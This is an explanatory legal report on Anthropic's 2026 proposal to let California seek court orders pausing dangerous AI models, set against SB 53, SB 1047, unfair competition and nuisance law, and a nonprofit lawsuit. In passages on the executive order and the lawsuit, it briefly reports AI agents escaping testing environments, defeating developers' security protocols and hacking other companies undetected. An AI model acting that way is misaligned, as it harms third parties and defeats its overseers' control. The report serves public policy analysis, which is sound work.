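# Legal questions raised by Anthropic's 2026 proposal for injunctions against AI model releases

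## What did Anthropic ask California to do?

In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 October 2026 (the "October letter"), the AI company Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed that California's government should be able to ask a court to block an AI model that poses a serious risk. California already has a law on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. The law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, or face civil penalties. Those penalties apply only after a violation, whereas a court order could stop a model before it harmed anyone. A court order also raises legal questions that a fine does not, such as how much danger the state would have to prove and whether releasing a model counts as speech.

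### From evaluator to court

Under Anthropic's proposal, an independent evaluator would test a developer's models and safety practices and report risks to California's attorney general. An attorney general who concluded that the model could cause a catastrophe in the near term could then seek a court order pausing it, and a judge would decide. This account comes from *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), an article on the news site The Next Web that relays Politico's reporting.

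The evaluator would supply findings, but neither the evaluator nor the attorney general could halt a release alone. It is unclear whether the attorney general could go to court without an evaluator's report, or whether the developer could respond to the report first.

Under Anthropic's proposal, an official who wants to block a model has to sue, and the model stays in use until a judge orders otherwise. Other proposals let officials act first. *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI models*, a Reuters story (Rozen, 2026), describes a plan that a bipartisan group of US senators debated in September. The federal government could block the release of certain models it considered unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. A House bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let US officials order companies to shut down models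 that endanger human life or the economy. Anthropic's proposal protects a developer from a mistaken official but causes some delay when the official is right.

In June, Rozen recounts, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to immediately restrict foreign access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds. The Commerce Department later lifted the order. After that episode, Anthropic argued that the government should block models only through a fair and transparent evaluation process, and that this power belonged with the federal government rather than the states, though it treated the matter as an evolving conversation. In its October letter, Anthropic seems to have changed its position on whether states should have this power.

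According to Stanciuc, a court order could stop a model's release, its use inside the company, or further work on it. Developers commonly use a new model on their own code and research before releasing it to customers, and the model can do damage at that stage. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced new safety recommendations and cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. An order that covered only release would not address such incidents in a model still being tested.

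It is unclear how serious a risk would have to be before the government could seek an injunction. Anthropic wrote that when a review finds a "serious risk", "the government should be able to ask a court to block it". In Politico's paraphrase, the attorney general would need to see a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, which is a much narrower standard. The two could be consistent if a serious risk is what the evaluator reports and a near-term catastrophic risk is what justifies going to court. It is also unclear what Anthropic meant by "catastrophic". SB 53 defines catastrophic risk roughly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Anthropic may have had that definition in mind, but the news accounts do not establish it.

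### The rest of the letter

Anthropic also wanted outside safety auditors to work inside the leading AI companies. Stanciuc writes that the companies would pay into a state-run fund instead of paying the auditors directly. This is probably because, as in financial auditing, an auditor who depends on a client for fees has a reason to go easy on it. Large developers would also publish risk reports at least every six months.

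These measures matter to the court proposal because an attorney general's office has no obvious way to learn on its own that an unreleased model is dangerous. Auditors inside the company would be well placed to notice. It is unclear whether Anthropic meant those auditors to be the same people as the evaluators who report to the attorney general. If they are, their independence becomes a legal issue as well as a practical one, because their findings would probably be the state's main evidence and the developer's lawyers would challenge those findings.

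In the letter, Anthropic was less enthusiastic about kill switches, which shut down an entire model in an emergency. It agreed that every leading AI company should be able to shut its models down quickly, but objected to a law that required nothing more. In a passage that Rozen quotes, it wrote that requirements to build kill switches could give officials a "false sense of reassurance". It preferred narrower steps, such as disabling one misbehaving AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) or cutting off one customer's access, and argued that these would be more effective.

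That preference is slightly at odds with the main proposal, since an order to stop all use of a model is about as blunt as a kill switch. However, a kill switch is a technical means of stopping a model that is already running, while a court order legally compels an unwilling company to stop. If the model were already running, the order would work only if the company had the technical means to comply.

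### The executive order behind the letter

Anthropic was responding to an order that Newsom had signed four weeks earlier, on 18 September. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited as reasons several apparent attempts by individuals to create bioweapons with AI products, and cases in which AI agents had defeated their developers' security protocols and hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. It also noted that some industry leaders were themselves calling for slower development and stricter regulation. The accompanying announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), singled out an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

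The executive order placed no new duties on AI companies. It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to send the governor recommendations on changing state law, which the agency had to develop with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and with "national experts". Newsom told the agency to consider at least four changes:

- requiring large frontier developers to host independent verification organizations in their labs for periodic audits and evaluations
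- requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers have to file
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent verification organization checking on an ongoing basis that it works
- widening the definition of the critical safety incidents that companies must report, so that it takes in a range of loss-of-control incidents

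The list does not include court orders against models, but the words "at least" allowed for other ideas, such as Anthropic's proposal. Newsom asked the agency about the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of the changes, but did not expressly ask whether they would survive a constitutional challenge.

California was already setting up part of the system that Anthropic's plan would need. Earlier in September Newsom had signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organizations, bodies that assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. Another new law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Under the executive order, the agency must publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and carry out the first of its duties on auditors by 1 December 2027. Even if the legislature quickly passed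 a power that depended on certified evaluators, the state could therefore hardly use it before the middle of 2027.

Five days after signing the order, Newsom named four experts to advise on the recommendations, which the agency was responsible for making. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists them as Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who works on AI alignment and the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich of Stanford University, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

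California had considered a kill switch before. In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Kuang (2026) wrote for the news site CalMatters that Newsom was reviving parts of SB 1047, a bill stricter than SB 53 that he had vetoed two years before. The GovOps report of 18 November, which responded to the executive order, included a proposal to give the state itself authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

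### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI sent Newsom its own recommendations on 20 October. Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI supported shutdown controls and auditors inside the companies but did not back court orders to block risky models. The two companies therefore agreed on much of what Newsom had asked about, though Anthropic was more doubtful about shutdown controls. They differed on court orders, an idea Anthropic had added.

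OpenAI did not necessarily oppose the proposal by leaving it out of its list, and the published accounts don't include its reasons, if it gave any. Still, the omission means that Anthropic's letter is not evidence of an industry consensus in favor of court orders.

### What is known about the letter

Politico broke the story on 27 October, and Reuters followed a day later. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the letter was genuine, while Newsom's office did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Rozen's story quotes Anthropic's sentence about asking a court to block a model and its remark about false reassurance. Most of the detail is paraphrased, including the attorney general's role, the near-term test and the order's possible reach into a company's internal work, which all come from Politico. Rozen describes the proposal only as a way to block a model's release.

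The exact wording would matter to a lawyer because "near-term" might mean days or a year, and a judge who "may" block a model has more freedom than one who "must". The proposal is in a letter to the governor, not a draft statute, so if the legislature took up the idea, its drafters would have to settle these points.

Legal commentary on the October letter is scarce. Rozen covers it as political news and quotes no lawyer on whether such orders would be lawful. There is more discussion of the federal draft, an AI safety bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October, one day after the letter's date. Stanciuc describes the draft as a similar case made in Washington, with the Commerce Department in the attorney general's role. Because the two texts are similar and became public within two weeks of each other, criticism of one can easily be mistaken for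 criticism of the other. Most of the legal questions about California's version can be addressed only by inference from general statutes and earlier rulings.

### The court orders, and two objections to them

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing something. A company that disobeys one faces penalties for contempt of court, in addition to any penalties for the original conduct. Judges can issue injunctions at different stages of a lawsuit, and the stage determines how much the state has to show and how long the order lasts.

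The quickest form of injunction is the temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that keeps things as they are until a judge can hear both sides. A preliminary injunction lasts until trial. In deciding whether to grant one, a judge considers who is likely to win the case and who would be hurt in the meantime by granting or refusing it. If the state wins at trial, the judge can issue a permanent injunction based on the facts proven there.

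Suppose an evaluator told the attorney general on a Monday that a model due for release on Friday could help an amateur make a pathogen. The attorney general would ask for a temporary restraining order that week and a preliminary injunction soon after. A trial might be a year or more away, and by then the developer would quite possibly have replaced the model, so the preliminary injunction hearing could well decide the matter in practice. In Politico's paraphrase, the court would "pause" the model, which suggests these two temporary orders, but Anthropic may also have meant a permanent injunction after trial.

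Opponents of such an order would have two main constitutional arguments. The first is that a model's code or output is speech under the First Amendment, so blocking its release would be a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it happens. Courts very rarely allow prior restraints. The second is that federal law preempts the state law behind the order. Under preemption, valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it or regulates a field Congress has reserved for federal law.

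## Can a California court already halt an AI model?

A California court can probably halt an AI model in some circumstances, but no California statute gives courts that power over AI models specifically. SB 53 provides for fines against developers but not injunctions. A lawyer who wants to stop a model has to rely on older, more general law, mainly the Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers harms to a whole community. In November, four nonprofits invoked both against the largest AI companies.

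### What SB 53 allows

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. A developer incurs the penalty if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a document that the act requires
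- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its own compliance
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own safety framework

For the smallest company covered, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

SB 53 does not list releasing a dangerous model as a violation. If a developer assesses a model, publishes its finding that the risk is high and releases the model anyway, it violates SB 53 only if its own framework prohibited such a release.

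The penalty section does not mention injunctions, but another part of the act allows them. An employee who works on safety risks and suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction against the employer. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

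Other California statutes expressly provide for injunctions. One, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1749.8.4*, lets the attorney general seek both penalties and injunctions. In the state's AI transparency law, which is next to SB 53 in the code, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4* lets public lawyers seek injunctions against some companies that license an AI system, but it provides only a penalty against the system's provider.

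A developer would cite these examples to argue that the legislature deliberately left injunctions out of SB 53. It could also cite a California Legislature analysis that described the bill's approach as "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of SB 1047. The attorney general would respond that, under section 5(c) of the act, SB 53's duties add to those in other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", which includes the Unfair Competition Law. The attorney general seems to have the better argument, so SB 53 probably leaves other routes to an injunction open even though it doesn't create one.

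### The Unfair Competition Law

The Unfair Competition Law, which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, prohibits any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Under section 17203, a court may enjoin anyone who engages in such a practice or proposes to, so a plaintiff does not have to wait until a model is released.

Section 17204 governs who may sue. The attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can bring a case without having lost anything themselves. A private plaintiff must have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the practice, a condition voters added in 2004 through Proposition 64.

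Government lawyers often use this law. The California Attorney General invoked it against the streaming service Sling TV in a 2025 *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. In May 2026, a suit in the name of the people of California used it to seek an injunction against Meta over scam advertisements, according to the law firm BLB&G's page *People of the State of California v. Meta*.

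These cases concern the treatment of consumers, but an injunction can also require changes to a company's core business. In 2020 the attorney general and three city attorneys won a preliminary injunction that barred Uber and Lyft from classifying their drivers as independent contractors. A state appeal court upheld it, although the companies argued that it would force them to rebuild their operations. The state had an advantage because a recent statute, AB 5, defined who counted as an employee and expressly allowed public lawyers to seek injunctions.

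An "unlawful" claim under California's Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff seek an injunction based on a violation of another law, even if that law has no enforcement provision of its own. LawAI, a legal research institute, discussed a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data and has no such provision. It thought the law would probably be enforced through the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 has its own penalty, so it is less certain that violating it could support an injunction in the same way. However, remedies under the Unfair Competition Law add to those in other statutes unless the legislature expressly provides otherwise.

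Suppose a developer's published framework ruled out releasing any model that could help an amateur make a pathogen unless certain safeguards were in place, and the developer then prepared to release such a model without them. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, so the release would violate SB 53 and therefore be an unlawful practice. The attorney general could ask a court to forbid the release until the safeguards were ready. This argument is an inference from the two statutes, and published commentary on the October letter does not seem to have addressed it.

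A weakness of this argument is that developers write their own frameworks. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that expected a lawsuit could loosen its commitments first, and a vague framework would give a court little to enforce.

A practice can be "unfair" without violating another law, but California courts have not settled which test applies when the plaintiff is not a business competitor. Some judges weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness, while others require a link to a policy declared by the legislature. The attorney general could find such a policy in SB 53's opening findings, which include the statement that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models".

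A developer would probably respond by citing *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), in which the California Supreme Court held that judges cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to forbid what the legislature has permitted. But the court distinguished between permitting an activity and merely not prohibiting it. SB 53 neither prohibits the release of dangerous models nor clearly permits it.

A claim of "fraudulent" conduct would be less useful for halting a model. If a developer misled the public about a model's safety, a court would most naturally order the developer to correct the statement, and the developer could then keep offering the model.

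Even if the plaintiff has a good claim, a judge could be reluctant to decide it. California appeal courts have sometimes declined to decide unfair competition cases that would have required them to set policy in a complex field, such as health care financing. Deciding whether a new AI model's benefits justify its risks arguably also requires setting policy.

### Public nuisance

Section 3479 of the Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly, as anything harmful to health or anything that obstructs the free use of property in a way that interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. Under section 3480, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or neighborhood, or a considerable number of people, at the same time. Pollution and blocked roads are typical examples.

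The plaintiff must show that the defendant caused or helped cause the interference, and that the interference is substantial and unreasonable. An interference is unreasonable, roughly, if the harm outweighs the social value of the defendant's conduct. For a widely used AI model that value could be large, and the developer could cite it in its defense.

The attorney general and other public lawyers can sue over a public nuisance on behalf of everyone affected. A private person can sue only if the nuisance is specially injurious to them, which generally means they have suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else.

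California courts have applied nuisance law to products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeal court upheld a judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous to children. The court held them responsible for cleaning up houses built before 1951. A developer that released a model knowing it was useful to attackers would be in a somewhat similar position.

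Lead paint had been poisoning children for decades, whereas a model awaiting release has usually hurt nobody outside the company. Courts can stop a nuisance before it happens, but they want harm to be probable, not just possible. Nuisance law therefore seems better suited to a model that is already in use and has, for example, repeatedly broken into other companies' systems.

### The November 2026 lawsuit

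On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXSI, in San Francisco Superior Court. Swenson (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits had asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin filed the complaint for them.

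Accounts of the order the plaintiffs want differ slightly. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* (2026) describes a freeze on frontier models until there are safety guardrails and public accountability, which suggests that the order could eventually end. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that the plaintiffs want to bar further development of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In both accounts, the request is far broader than Anthropic's proposal, which concerns one model at a time.

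The main claim is under the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny, a blog that reviewed a copy of the complaint, lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems
- building AI that matches human abilities across the board (artificial general intelligence) or exceeds them (superintelligence)
- putting advanced AI into use when it carries a risk of catastrophe
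- putting AI into use that hacks other people's computers
- putting AI into use that its developers could lose control of

None of these is in itself a violation of SB 53, and an "unlawful" claim has to rest on some law. The plaintiffs may have public nuisance in mind, since they argue that the companies' conduct is one. Swenson reports that they allege in their unfair competition claim that the companies put public health at risk and interfered with people's use of their own property, including computers. This is close to section 3479's definition of a nuisance. If they use nuisance this way, the plaintiffs could argue that they have to meet only the Unfair Competition Law's conditions for suing, and not the rule that a private plaintiff in a nuisance case must have a special injury.

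Hacking is the practice most obviously covered by other statutes. California's computer crime law forbids knowingly accessing a system without permission. A developer would argue that it did not know what its AI agent was doing, but that argument gets weaker with each incident the developer learns about.

The plaintiffs cite as evidence documented cyberattacks by AI systems and warnings from the companies' own executives. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint quotes a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world. It also cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the future of AI has a roughly 25% chance of going "really, really badly". Such statements help show that the companies knew about the danger, as the paint companies did. They are much weaker evidence that a particular company's next model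 will cause a particular harm, because both men were talking about AI in general.

### Whether the nonprofits can sue

Because the plaintiffs are private organizations, they must show that they lost money or property. They allege that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that each company's models threatened.

The leading case on this theory is *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2023. Aetna, an insurer, had a policy that discouraged its network doctors from referring patients to out-of-network providers. The association, which represents physicians, offered evidence that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy. The lower courts held that this was not a loss that allowed it to sue, but the Supreme Court reversed. It held that an organization can sue if it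 spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its genuine, preexisting mission, provided that the spending is separate from the cost of the lawsuit. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether Aetna had broken the law.

The four nonprofits fit this pattern fairly well, but the companies could raise some objections. The Alliance for Secure AI presumably works on AI risk all the time, so a defendant could argue that it was doing its usual work and diverted no resources. Heat Initiative, which focuses on children's safety online, may find it easier to show that it diverted staff from other work, but harder to show that cyberattacks or bioweapons threatened its mission.

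The medical association could also point to one policy of one company, whereas the nonprofits have to connect their spending to each of five defendants, and to practices such as recursive self-improvement that mostly happen inside the companies. But judges generally assume early in a case that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so a complaint that specifies who stopped doing what would probably survive a first challenge on this point.

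### The companies' response, and a similar case in Florida

Meta declined to comment on the suit, according to a Reuters report cited by Bot Mutiny, and the other companies did not immediately respond. No defendant had filed an answer by 13 November. *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies, seek halt to new AI model* (Dino, 17 November 2026) reports no ruling and no reply from the companies.

A Florida case is closer to what Anthropic proposes, because a state attorney general brought it. James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Altman in June over the safety of ChatGPT. According to the privacy group EPIC, the complaint alleges unfair and deceptive trade practices under Florida law, public nuisance, and a breach of OpenAI's duty of care to consumers. Similar legal grounds are available in California.

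Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that Florida asked the judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had additional safeguards. The filing may have had an effect before any ruling, though OpenAI could have had other reasons to pause. A Florida decision would not bind a California judge, but it could be an early sign of how courts treat such requests under general law.

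### Why an attorney general would have an easier case

Section 17204 allows California's attorney general to sue on the public's behalf, so the attorney general would not need the argument about diverted resources. The special injury rule in nuisance cases would not apply either. The attorney general could therefore go straight to whether the model is dangerous, without the year or more that the nonprofits could spend litigating their right to sue.

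Bonds are another obstacle for private plaintiffs. Those who win a preliminary injunction normally have to post one to compensate the defendant if the court later decides that it should not have granted the order. A halt at five of the largest AI companies could cost them billions of dollars, and the nonprofits could not afford a bond anywhere near that amount. California law exempts the state from this requirement.

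The attorney general would also have better access to evidence. The nonprofits have relied largely on public incidents and statements, and they can't demand documents from the companies until the court allows it. The attorney general can issue subpoenas during an investigation, before filing a lawsuit. SB 53 also protects safety employees who tell the attorney general about a serious danger, so the office might learn of a model that the public doesn't know exists.

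Finally, the attorney general could seek an order against one model, supported by its test results, which would be easier for a judge to grant than an order against all future models from five companies. But the attorney general would still have to prove an unlawful or unfair practice or a nuisance, meet the usual test for an injunction, and answer any defense based on free speech or federal law.

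### What an express statute would change

Anthropic's proposal would mainly give the attorney general a clear legal ground for seeking an injunction. Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model could help an amateur make a pathogen. The developer has published every document that SB 53 requires, its framework does not rule out the release, and nobody has been hurt. Under present law, the attorney general would have to argue that the release is "unfair", which has no settled meaning in this context, or that it is a threatened nuisance. Under a statute like the one in the October letter, the danger itself would be the ground for the injunction, and the two sides could argue about whether the evaluator was right.

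A judge would also have less reason to decline the case on policy grounds, because the legislature would already have decided that courts should stop models above a certain level of risk. The legislature had similarly settled the policy in the Uber and Lyft case by passing AB 5.

The proposal would also change how information reaches the attorney general. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. The office must limit access to people with a specific need to know. Under the plan in the October letter, evaluators' findings would go directly to the attorney general.

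Drafters would still have to decide whether anyone besides the attorney general could enforce the new law. If the statute prohibited companies from releasing models above the risk threshold, a release would become an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. District attorneys could then sue, as could nonprofits that met the test in the Aetna case, even if the legislature had meant to leave the decision to the attorney general. To prevent that, the legislature would have to expressly make the attorney general's power exclusive. SB 53 reserves only the collection of its penalties to the attorney general.

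## How does the proposal differ from SB 1047?

SB 1047 would have made it illegal to release a dangerous AI model. Under the October letter, as news accounts describe it, releasing a model would remain legal until a judge ordered the company to stop. Both proposals would let the attorney general seek an injunction before a model had hurt anyone. Anthropic objected to that provision of SB 1047 in August 2024 and proposed a version of it two years later.

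State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, and the legislature passed it in late August 2024. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Wiener had amended the bill substantially that August, so descriptions from earlier in the summer are often wrong about the final version, especially about enforcement.

### The ban on release

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", mainly those whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. A model made by further training a covered model also counted if the extra computing was large enough and cost over $10 million.

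Section 22603(c) prohibited a developer from making a covered model available for commercial or public use if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The developer could not use the model internally either, except to train it, evaluate it or comply with the law. A company could therefore test a dangerous model but could not have it write the company's software. The bill defined critical harm as any of the following:

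- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

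Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 gave no number of deaths or injuries, so it was unclear what counted as "mass casualties". It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. If a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, its developer might have argued that the model only repeated published material. But Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a bioweapon made through expert synthesis of obscure virology papers would still count as a critical harm.

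The bill did not define "unreasonable risk" either. In negligence law, whether a risk is reasonable depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, and on how burdensome it would be to avoid. A court would probably have used a similar approach and considered the model's benefits as well as its dangers. The bill did list factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, such as the quality of its safety protocol and how that protocol compared with other developers'. But the ban did not depend on reasonable care, so a developer that had tested its model carefully could still have violated it by releasing the model if the remaining risk was unreasonable.

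*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June version, states that the bill prohibited the use of models "only in extreme cases" and was not a licensing system. Developers did not need the state's permission to release a model, but they had to judge for themselves whether a release was legal.

New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 in its RAISE Act, which would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act closer to SB 53.

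### The shutdown duty

Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself and every modified version that the developer controlled. The duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, so a developer could still publish a model for anyone to run.

The developer's safety protocol had to describe in detail when the developer would shut a model down. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, since a hospital or power company might by then depend on the model. Companies that operated large computing clusters had to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run such models.

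Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to ask a court to order a shutdown, because no official could order one directly. The bill's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models would have made such an order easier to carry out, since a developer could hardly have argued that it had no means of stopping its model.

### How the attorney general could have enforced it

Under section 22606, the attorney general could sue over any violation of the act. The remedies included an injunction, civil penalties, damages, punitive damages, attorney's fees and any other relief the court considered appropriate.

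SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and the penalty for later violations at 30%. A developer that had spent $1 billion on computing could have owed up to $100 million for a first violation, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

However, the attorney general could have collected these penalties only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or was an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The section set no such condition for an injunction. If a developer had failed to publish its safety protocol without causing or threatening any such harm, the attorney general could have asked a court to order it to comply but could not have fined it. SB 53 allows a fine in that situation but does not provide for an injunction.

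The earlier 3 July version of the California Legislature's *CA SB1047* set different conditions. The attorney general could seek penalties for any violation from 2026 on, whether or not it had caused harm. A court could grant an injunction only if the model had already caused harm or was an imminent risk to public safety. That version also expressly allowed the court to order a developer to modify a model, shut it down fully or delete it.

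The August amendments made the condition about harm or imminent risk apply to penalties instead of injunctions, and removed the references to shutdown and deletion. Calvin described the change to injunctions as a simplification that brought the bill closer to existing California law. Under that law, Calvin wrote, a court grants an injunction only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury, so the bar would have been "high but reachable when truly necessary". Calvin may have slightly overstated the bar, because courts can apply the usual test less strictly when a statute expressly authorizes an injunction.

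The amendments therefore weakened the bill's penalties, but on paper they gave the attorney general more room to seek an injunction early. Removing the words "full shutdown" probably changed little about what a court could order, since an injunction can bar a company from operating a model and the final text still allowed other appropriate relief.

Wiener also dropped the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have issued safety guidance and advised the attorney general on violations. He moved some of its duties to the Government Operations Agency, including writing binding rules for the auditors that developers would have had to hire each year.

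### SB 1047, SB 53 and the October letter compared

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | October letter, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Any violation of the act, including release despite an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Missing or false documents, an unreported incident, or breach of the developer's own framework | A near-term risk of catastrophic harm, after a report from an independent evaluator |
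| **Who acts** | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| **Who decides** | A court | A court | A court |
| **Remedies** | Injunction, damages, and penalties of up to 10% or 30% of computing cost if there was harm or imminent risk | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Order pausing the model, possibly including internal use and further work |
| **Is release itself unlawful?** | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | Only if the developer's framework rules it out | Apparently not, until a court forbids it |

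SB 1047 would have given a developer more reason than the October letter's proposal would to hold back, on its own initiative, a model it had doubts about. If a developer had released a dangerous model before the government knew about it, the release would have violated SB 1047 from the first day, and the developer could have owed penalties and damages if the model then caused harm. Under the proposal, the attorney general could ask a court to stop the model, but the developer apparently would owe nothing for the period before the order.

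The October letter's test also seems narrower than SB 1047's. Politico's paraphrase of the letter refers to a near-term risk, while SB 1047's ban covered an unreasonable risk of critical harm at any time in the future. If Anthropic meant "catastrophic" in SB 53's sense, the financial threshold would be $1 billion instead of SB 1047's $500 million. The reported proposal covers only dangerous models, but under SB 1047 the attorney general could also have sought an injunction over an inadequate protocol or a missed audit.

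The October letter goes further than SB 1047 in one respect, because Anthropic's plan would give the attorney general a regular source of warnings from outside evaluators. Without one, the attorney general might seldom use a power to act before release. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would often have learned of possible harms too late to stop a release, because a developer would have had up to 30 days after first using or releasing a model to submit a statement that included its assessment of them. The annual auditors would have checked whether the developer was complying with the act, but would not have had to determine whether a particular model was safe. An employee could have warned the attorney general earlier, since the bill protected whistleblowers.

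### What Anthropic wanted in 2024

Anthropic first took a formal position on the bill in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It did not support the bill as written but offered to do so if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed. The most important change was to replace most enforcement before harm with deterrence. Each company would decide for itself how to prevent a catastrophe and would be liable if it caused one.

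Under Anthropic's plan, developers would have had to publish a safety protocol, but the state would not have prescribed or enforced its contents. If a poor protocol had materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would have shared the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic contrasted such misuse with a terrorist's use of a laptop, because the laptop's maker can't realistically prevent an attack, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help.

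Anthropic argued mainly that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, and applying it to their first product launch had still uncovered many ambiguities. It said state officials with no experience of developing AI models could easily require the wrong precautions. A company that was liable for the outcome would have a reason to find the right ones.

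Deterrence works less well for the largest disasters. A company worth $5 billion that causes $400 billion in damage cannot pay for most of it, so the threat of liability gives the company too little reason to be careful. Compensation also can't undo mass deaths. Stopping a model early has the most obvious advantage in these cases.

Anthropic's detailed list of amendments to SB 1047 would have kept enforcement before harm for three purposes: "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety", a company's failure to develop, publish or implement a protocol, and materially false statements about one. Anthropic also wanted to replace deletion of a dangerous model with "full securing", in which the developer would keep a few copies under strict security, because deletion could destroy something that had taken enormous effort to build.

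Wiener adopted many of these suggestions but not all. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, titled *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) like the July letter, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". He added that the company was not certain of this, and the letter did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

One of Anthropic's remaining concerns was that the attorney general could still use injunctions to enforce the whole bill before any harm had occurred. It thought this power was much narrower than the earlier enforcement provisions but "still a vector for overreach". It was also uneasy about the state's new power over auditors. Overall, it expected the burdens to be manageable if officials used their powers judiciously.

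### How far Anthropic's position has changed

In 2024 Anthropic treated the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before harm as a drawback of SB 1047, but in October 2026 it recommended such a power. Published accounts do little to explain this difference. Rozen writes that the October letter echoed Anthropic's earlier policy proposals, but reports no explanation from the company and quotes no critic on the difference.

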